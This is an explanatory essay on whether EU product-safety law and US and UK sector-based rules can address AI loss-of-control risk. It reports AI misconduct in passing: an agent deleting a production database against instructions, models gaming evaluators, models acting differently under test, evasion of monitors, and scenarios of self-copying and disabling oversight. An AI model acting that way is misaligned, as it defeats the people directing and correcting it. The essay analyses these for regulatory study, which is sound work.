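# Regulating AI as a Product or Tool, and What Becomes of Loss-of-Control Risk

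## Product rules, tools and loss of control: the basic terms

Most laws about artificial intelligence treat it as something that people make, sell and use. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), introducing *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product-safety legislation, which treats AI systems as products to be made safe through common European rules. According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, AI should also serve as a tool for people. These ideas differ slightly. Under product framing, the maker must show that an artefact is safe for a stated purpose before selling it, while tool framing attributes an instrument's effects to the people who make and use it.

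A growing number of governments and researchers also worry about loss of control, which roughly means that humans can no longer reliably direct an AI, change it or switch it off. It is an open question whether rules for products and tools can handle that risk, and readers need some terms from both subjects to follow the argument.

### How a toy reaches the shops, and how it leaves them

Toy regulation shows how product-safety law works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) replaces a 2009 directive on toys, and makers have until August 2030 to switch to the new rules, according to *Tech Watch*, from the testing company Eurofins. The regulation covers products for play by children under 14. It sets essential requirements, which fix the result a maker must achieve and mostly leave the method open. Particular requirements deal with known hazards such as fire, toxic chemicals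 and electric shock. A general safety requirement covers other hazards, because new toys may have hazards that nobody has listed. Makers must consider both the intended and the foreseeable use of a toy, taking into account that children are less careful than adults.

It is hard to test in a laboratory whether a toy is "safe", so standards bodies write technical standards with measurable limits and test methods. Once the EU's official gazette lists such a standard, authorities presume that a toy built to it meets the essential requirements that the standard covers. The toy must then pass a check before sale, called conformity assessment. The maker may do this check itself if it has applied listed standards for every requirement. Otherwise an independent testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, must examine the design. According to CECheck's guide for manufacturers, *Toy Safety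 Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, the great majority of toys qualify for self-assessment. After the assessment, the maker affixes the CE mark and may sell the toy throughout the EU.

Most of these duties are triggered by "placing on the market", which means the first time anyone makes the product available in the EU. Some product laws, including the AI Act, also cover "putting into service", which means supplying a product for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

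Once goods are on sale, public authorities carry out market surveillance. They check products, demand corrections, order unsafe goods off the shelves and, if necessary, order a recall from customers. National authorities warn each other through an alert system called Safety Gate. Enforcement is patchy. The European Commission judged the 2009 toy directive generally effective but still found many unsafe toys on the market. In a 2026 sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, 42% lacked required safety information, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). A missing contact address doesn't make a product dangerous, but it makes the seller harder to trace if the product proves unsafe.

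Lifts and machinery go through much the same sequence, because the EU drafts its product laws from a common template, the New Legislative Framework. The framework consists of a 2008 regulation on accreditation and the CE mark, a 2008 decision containing model provisions, and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The AI Act follows this template for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's strictest system-level duties because of their use or their role in a regulated product. The template may change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a Commission plan to review it, together with the rules on standardisation, as a "European product act". A talking doll that contains AI must satisfy both toy law and AI law, and the EU's toy regulation leaves the hazards of the AI to the AI Act.

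### Models, systems and agents

AI law regulates something harder to point to than a doll. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of such tasks. An AI system combines a model with its interface, its standing instructions, other software and the computers that run it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human direction. It might create files, take actions on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents.

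The same model can pose very different dangers in a translation app and in an agent that has a company's passwords. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the AI Act, takes this into account. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, applies only to models, but its signatories accept that they should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

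The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, defines providers of general-purpose models in nearly the same way and treats placing the model on the EU market as the decisive act. A deployer uses the system. If a bank buys software to score loan applicants, the bank is the deployer, the software company is the provider of the system, and the laboratory whose model runs inside the software is the provider of the model. When a laboratory builds an agent and uses it for its own research, the laboratory is both maker and user, and there is no sale.

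### Two definitions of loss of control

The Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report set different thresholds for loss of control. The Code refers to risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Code's definition therefore depends on whether human control is reliable, while the report's depends on whether anyone can regain it.

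Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, give an example where the two differ. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Code's sentence arguably covers this case, because users could not reliably direct the agent, but the report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues were using the report's 2025 wording, "no clear path to regaining control", and pointed out that it left unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery were possible but very costly. It does count under the main text of the 2026 edition, though the glossary keeps the old phrase.

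But their reading of the Code is open to doubt. The sentence belongs to a list of systemic risks, and under the Code a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code also directs readers to settle doubts about the list by the probability and severity of harm. The definition therefore covers many kinds of event, but one as small as the loss of a single database would hardly qualify.

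Other writers use the term more loosely still. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complains that it covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper notes that a chatbot which gets round one of its guardrails is technically out of control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They searched 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and could estimate the cost of 12. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a US government threshold for national-level events.

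The labels are useful, but the chart that goes with them is less so. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop, so the chart can't show a small harm that nobody can stop.

The Code's wording, extended from models to systems, is the better working definition for most purposes. It has regulatory consequences, and regulators can use it to describe a loss of control while the situation can still be repaired.

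### Sudden loss, gradual loss

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish "decisive" loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, from "accumulative" loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger leads to loss of control. An example of decisive loss would be a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers and resists removal. Accumulative loss could
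occur if a government handed one decision after another to AI until no official remembered how to make them.

The literature also separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss the AI's own behaviour undermines control, while in passive loss people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This distinction is separate from the one between sudden and gradual loss. For example, an agent could widen its own access a little each month, which would be active and gradual. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active form.

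Gradual, passive loss of control is hard for product law to address because it can happen without any single product being defective. Every ministry and bank may have bought a system that met all its requirements. The harm comes from how many systems they bought and how much they relied on them, so there is nothing obvious to recall.

### Broken systems and wrong goals

A toy usually becomes dangerous because it is badly made or breaks. AI systems can malfunction too, and an agent may lose track of a long task and delete the wrong files. But an AI can also work competently towards a goal that nobody wanted it to have. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned to reach that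 location instead of collecting the coin, as its trainers thought they had taught it to do.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the target itself is wrong. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Goal misgeneralisation and misspecification can both lead to misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues count every failure to operate as intended as a malfunction, including misalignment. But Stix and colleagues distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, and argue that either could trigger a loss of control and that solving alignment would therefore not remove the risk.

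The difference matters most to a regulator during testing. Repeated trials have a fair chance of exposing a part that fails one time in fifty, but the coin agent would have passed any number of trials with the coin in its usual place. Worse, according to Bengio and colleagues, some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two. Examining each component is not enough either because, as Barrett and colleagues stress, every AI in a larger system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

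Safety researchers measure a model's propensity, its tendency to behave in a certain way, separately from its capability, what it is able to do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 advanced models on misaligned motive, capability for harm and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often each failed by completing a harmful objective without a monitor detecting it. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with average failure rates. Some of that correlation was to be expected, because the researchers built the test cases from the same list of behaviours as the score. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, yet Gemini failed more often. This difference is more informative than the correlation, because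 a capability test alone would not have shown it.

### Where product law and loss of control fail to meet

The central question in product law is whether a product is safe for its purpose, whereas loss of control concerns what a system does outside any purpose that anyone gave it. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote makes this almost explicit by including in its definition of loss of control a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

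A defender of product law can reasonably reply that makers already have to think beyond the intended purpose, because they must allow for foreseeable use, and that the general safety requirement exists to cover hazards no one has listed. This resolves only part of the puzzle, because foreseeable use is something people do, such as a child chewing a doll's arm. If an agent copies itself to an outside server against everyone's wishes, nobody is using it to do so. Perhaps the law should extend "foreseeable use" to "foreseeable behaviour", but the maker would then have to predict the behaviour of a model that, as Bengio and colleagues observe, its own developers cannot fully predict or control.

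A second difficulty is that recall, the last resort of product law, works only if somebody can still get the product back or turn it off. In a severe loss of control, by definition, nobody can, so any legal protection has to work before control is lost.

None of this requires a high estimate of the risk. Experts disagree about whether outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and cites this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities and conditions that could lead to them.

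Defining loss of control does not require a view on whether AI has a mind. The technical definitions of "goal", "motive" and "deception" refer to behaviour, even though the words suggest an inner life. The Code defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by observable outputs and their effects, and state that they assume nothing about consciousness. An inspector can check whether a system keeps running after a shutdown command without deciding whether it wanted to keep running.

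### The AI Act's two layers, and the positions in dispute

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. Duties for systems depend mainly on how the system is used, and are heaviest for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, they depend on capability. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

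Opinions differ on whether this is the right approach. Some defend product-safety law as the best foundation available, while others would regulate AI by its use, sector by sector. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" doubt that it needs a special regime built around loss of control. Aviation and road-vehicle regulators offer a precedent, since they already certify machines that operate without direct control by a pilot or driver. China regulates much of AI as a service to the public. Other scholars want laws specifically for AI agents.

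They disagree on four questions. Do human oversight duties work when the system is an agent? What do the EU's systemic-risk rules require on loss of control? Does the law apply to a model before its release? And do the systemic-risk rules already treat models as agents, even though they use product vocabulary?

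## The case for regulating AI as a product

Defenders of the product approach don't want every AI system to go through the safety checks that a toy does. The AI Act reserves its strict duties for high-risk systems, so those duties could keep an agent under control only if the agent were classified as high-risk. For many agents, that classification depends on how the seller describes them.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

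Article 6 of the Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk based on existing product law. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explain Article 6 with practical examples, such a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, and the product must also be required to undergo an independent assessment.

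Annex I of the AI Act has two parts. Section A lists the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, pressure equipment and similar goods. Makers of these goods must comply with both the AI Act and their own sector's law. Section B lists the laws on vehicles, aircraft and some other products. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to these products, but similar requirements are due to be added later to their sectors' own rules.

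A safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The draft guidelines use household gas appliances as an example. Software that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though its only purpose is to save energy. Software that sets the heating to suit the family's habits is not one, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

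The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only specified uses within each area count, such as ranking job applicants or scoring a person's creditworthiness. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission adds that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, though it can help show that a task is merely preparatory. A system therefore doesn't fall under Annex III just because it operates without human involvement.

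Both routes depend heavily on intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse usually doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk, but once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider has to plan for it.

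### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as data comes in from the market. But the duty covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information.

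Article 15 requires the system to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Robustness means resilience to errors and faults, which under the Act the provider can achieve through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. Other articles cover training data, documentation, logs and human oversight (Article 14).

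The provider then carries out a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, it does this itself, since only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities.

A "substantial modification" starts the process again. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider set them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption works well enough for a diagnostic tool whose thresholds may drift within a known range. It is harder to see what the provider of a general-purpose agent would write down, because the agent's behaviour can change whenever a customer connects it to a new tool.

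### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to further units of the same design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

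The lawmakers gave late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. Standards matter more for AI than for toys, because an inspector can measure the lead in a toy's paint, but "an appropriate level of robustness" has no numerical threshold until a standard sets one. Where a Section A law allows self-assessment, as toy law does, the manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI can still use it only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the AI requirements. Until they do, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body to assess the product.

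The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Recital 7 excludes systems whose functions are solely to assist users, improve performance, automate tasks or provide convenience. The European Parliament and Council limited the effect by adding that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The combustion software would therefore still count as a safety component. The amendment probably removes doubtful cases more than dangerous ones, but it establishes that automating a task does not in itself make a system safety-relevant.

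Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. In the meantime, machine makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance.

The only mention of agents is in a new annex, which lists types of AI so that authorities can record which testing bodies are competent to assess which systems. "Agentic AI" appears there under emerging technologies, but the entry creates no duties for the makers of agents.

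### Two laws for products that keep changing

Two recent EU laws suggest that product law can work for some unfinished objects, although its critics often describe it as a law for finished ones.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. The maker's risk analysis must include hazards that will arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data on safety-related decisions. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

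Those duties come close to a rule against loss of control. They work partly because an engineer can draw a factory robot's movement space on a floor plan and put a fence around it. The limits of an agent with an email account are harder to define. The nearest equivalent would be a list of permitted accounts, tools and payments. A programmer could enforce such a list, but the AI Act doesn't specifically require one.

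The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation after harm. It covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Being able to send updates is enough to count as control, so a company that makes an agent and runs it on the company's own servers would find it hard to argue that the agent's behaviour was outside its control.

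The directive entitles people to compensation for injury, for damage to private property and for the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If an office agent wipes a company's database, the company must seek compensation under its contract or other law.

### An office agent goes through the test

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads and sends email, writes and runs code, and pays invoices from the customer's bank account. The agent is an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition includes machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy.

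Annex I doesn't cover this agent, because office software isn't a regulated product like a lift or a medical device, and the agent isn't part of one. Even if it were, its most obvious failures, such as sending the firm's whole balance to a fraudster, might not count as dangerous, because the European Commission does not regard purely financial loss as endangering anyone.

Whether the agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on which office tasks it does. Email, coding and paying invoices are not on the list. An agent that assigns work to staff based on response times or performance ratings is high-risk, because the list includes allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour. Annex III does not cover assigning work by who is free or who has a forklift permit. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the European Commission would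 assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose.

The draft guidelines read the critical infrastructure area narrowly, which makes it a weaker fit than it might seem for an agent with access to important computers. The area covers only safety components, and only at operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. It excludes components that serve solely for cybersecurity and those that prevent only non-physical harm. The draft also lists systems that optimise a digital network to suit customers' needs as an example of what falls outside.

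The classification therefore depends on how the provider describes the system. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat its intended purpose as including them. An agent advertised for any office task would then be high-risk. The same agent would fall outside the high-risk tier if the provider sold it for correspondence, coding and invoices, and clearly excluded hiring, staff evaluation and the other listed uses in all its documents. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

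The software is identical in both cases. Its ability to send messages, run code and move money made no difference at any step, and neither did whether anyone could stop it. Some rules still apply, including the Act's bans on harmful manipulation, its transparency rules and the duties on the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

If a customer later uses the restricted agent to screen job applicants, the customer changes its intended purpose, becoming the provider and taking on the provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies similar reasoning to multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot, arguing that the user sets the intended purpose by deciding what the tool is for. This reasoning fits paragraph 12 only if the seller has properly excluded the high-risk uses. Otherwise, the seller was responsible from the start.

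Under the Omnibus, the original seller must give the new provider technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the seller has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the seller out of the high-risk class can therefore also free it from helping a customer who ignores the statement. That customer then has a provider's full duties and perhaps very little knowledge of how the agent works.

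The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide. It had apparently not done so by the start of December. The most important question is whether the final version keeps paragraph 12, because without it a provider could more easily keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class by saying little about what the agent is for.

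### Why product law still has a good case

One advantage of regulating AI as a product is that, like the technical definitions of loss of control, it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. An inspector has to find out what the system is for, what happens when it fails and whether the maker took proper precautions.

Product regulation also places duties on firms that authorities can find. An agent has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose, but its provider has both. Another firm takes over the provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a high-risk purpose. The European Parliament and Council strengthened this part of the scheme in 2026. The AI Office now generally supervises both a general-purpose model and a system built on it when the same corporate group makes both, which should cover many of the agents that AI laboratories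 sell. If a company ignores an order to correct a fault, the AI Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

Product regulation also lets authorities take things off the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is critical of the Act but describes broad enforcement powers under it. Authorities can inspect premises unannounced, demand documents and datasets and, under some conditions, see source code. They can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, and can ask other companies to block the interfaces through which customers reach it. A recall could work better for an agent that runs on its provider's servers than for a toy, because nobody has to track down copies in customers' homes. It would work badly for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

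The argument from long experience is weaker than it sounds. European authorities have enforced product rules for decades, and a testing body that assesses medical devices already knows how to audit when it turns to AI. But nobody has experience of enforcing the high-risk AI rules, because they have not started to apply. Experience with products such as lifts is some evidence that the institutions work, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether an AI agent can safely use a bank account without supervision.

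The best argument for the product approach may be that legislators can change what triggers a duty. The Omnibus, for example, bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the rule, whatever its stated purpose for the system, if the system's design, training or capabilities make this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards are missing. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

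A similar clause could cover agents that copy themselves to outside servers or disable their own monitoring. It would replace "foreseeable use" with "foreseeable behaviour", and the EU has now shown that it can write such a rule. The word "reproducible" would be hard to apply to agents, because an agent may misbehave once in a long task and never under test, whereas an image generator will produce the forbidden picture again if an inspector repeats the request.

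### The objection that agents are not bounded objects

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than a missing clause. They argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the people involved. They consider these assumptions workable for much conventional AI, but an agent's risk depends on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has at a given moment, all of which can change after the assessment.

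Their main illustration is a vending machine. Anthropic let its AI model, Claude, run a small office shop. It found suppliers and managed stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. A later version with better models and oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but good results in one office were a poor guide to the next, which is uncomfortable for a regulator.

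The more precise criticism of Article 15 is that its accuracy requirement only makes sense if a task has a right answer, and many tasks people give to agents have none. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The robustness requirement suits agents better, but the Act treats robustness mainly as the ability to withstand technical faults. An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal has no such fault, so it could easily meet the requirement.

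They accept that Article 9 does better, because it requires providers to keep looking for risks after release. But it covers only risks that a provider can reduce through design or by providing information, and some failures arise only when an agent interacts with a particular customer's systems. The customer chooses the agent's tools and permissions, yet the Act requires the customer to do little more than monitor the agent and keep logs to ensure that it performs properly.

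Better standards could answer part of this objection. The authorities haven't finished writing them, and Article 15 does mention errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems. A good standard could require providers to test agents over long tasks, with changing tools and uncooperative users. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves allow that robustness might be read to include failures among several interacting agents. The classification problem is harder to fix with standards, because a standard for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to an agent outside that class.

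The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its AI Act help desk, notes that the Act has no separate category for agents and concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models therefore apply to agents too. The Commission calls these views preliminary and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety of agents.

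This is correct about the Act's scope, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act. But it doesn't answer their objection, which is about what follows from being an AI system. The office agent fits the definition, yet it can still fall outside every high-risk duty because its seller didn't mention hiring in the brochure.

The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another employment use, for example, but not a class for agents that can spend money, run code and act for days without supervision, regardless of what their owners use them for. The Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act again to create that class.

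## The case for regulating AI by its use, sector by sector

Supporters of regulation by use think the AI Act is right to base the office agent's risk class on its use, even though the software is identical whether or not it is classed as high-risk. A language model can do little harm drafting a birthday message, but if a hospital uses the same model to set drug doses, a mistake can kill someone. In their view, existing regulators should police AI in their own fields, and no authority needs power over the model itself.

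The best argument for regulating AI by sector is that existing regulators already know their fields. A medical regulator knows what a dosing error does to a patient and how often a nurse would catch it. A general AI authority would have to learn that from scratch, along with lending, housing and insurance. Rules on the model would also burden its use for writing a birthday message as heavily as its use for calculating a drug dose. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* defends sector-specific federal policy along these lines, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from their view of AI as a normal technology.

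### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant later change can require a new application. This process suits a surgical implant better than AI software, which its maker may want to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes in the first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers these plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance on them is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

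Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For example, a company that sells software for finding lung tumours on scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and commit to a minimum detection rate on a fixed set of test images. It would also have to consider whether retraining might make the software worse at reading older scans. If the new version met the minimum rate, the company could release it. Teaching the software to look for heart disease would fall outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

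The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. But the requirement to get a device authorised comes from statute, so a maker that departs from its plan risks selling an unauthorised device.

This is a good answer to the complaint that regulators can approve only finished products. It is less useful for agents, because a plan controls changes to the software, and a new tool can change what an agent does without changing its software. The tumour software is easier to approve because it can only mark a scan.

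### Bank rules that leave agents out

American bank supervisors have had guidance since 2011 on "model risk", the losses a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model, such as one that underestimates how many borrowers will default. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced that guidance. The new version covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from vendors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

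The agencies accept the central claim of regulation by use, noting that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another that uses a model for a different purpose. But they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore gives banks detailed advice on models that score loan applications, but none written for agents that could pay out the loans. Even the advice on conventional models is not binding, and the OCC states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it.

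Banks that use AI agents must still meet the general risk management and governance expectations that apply to everything they do, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. An opinion piece in American Banker criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. In April the agencies also planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

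Bank supervisors understand lending very well, but they evidently did not think this equipped them to write guidance on agents. That weakens the argument that sector regulators' knowledge qualifies them to regulate AI. A defender might call the supervisors' decision prudent, since a hasty rule for agents could be worse than none.

### Britain's five principles

The United Kingdom has applied this approach to its whole economy. A March 2023 government white paper set out five principles, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* lists as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. According to RPC's *UK AI regulation*, the government created no new AI regulator and left existing ones to interpret the principles in their own fields.

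The white paper treated autonomy and adaptivity as the two features that set AI apart, and warned that autonomy could make it hard to decide who was responsible for an outcome. It therefore asked each regulator to work out responsibility in context. This can work where the regulator already oversees the firm involved, such as a hospital or an insurer.

The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the structure but changed the emphasis. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, whereas Labour's action plan encourages them to promote innovation. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that AI "is already regulated" on a "context-specific approach". The government's programme of May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda,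 but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). It did include new powers for regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under relaxed or adapted rules (Privacy Laws & Business, *New regulatory sandbox powers*).

Some supporters want the principles to have more force. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer asked for a short act requiring existing regulators to adopt them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is a research body and cannot stop their release.

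### Colorado and "consequential decisions"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The original act required reasonable care from companies that built or used high-risk AI systems, and it called for annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops both. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

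Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* ties almost every duty to a "consequential decision", meaning a decision or action about a consumer that affects access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

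A landlord who turns down a prospective tenant after scoring them with software must explain the software's role within 30 days. The tenant can ask for a human to reconsider, but the landlord has to offer this only where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the software's output. These rules are useful protection against a careless automated refusal, but they don't cover an agent that deletes the landlord's accounts, because deleting accounts is not a decision about the tenant's access to housing.

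The act shares a weakness with the EU's draft guidelines. A chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations falls outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature gave that office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

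### Federal policy moves towards the model

The Trump administration endorsed regulation by sector in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). It asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them enforce "laws of general applicability", such as fraud laws, against AI companies. McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* notes that the recommendations do not address how existing agencies should coordinate enforcement.

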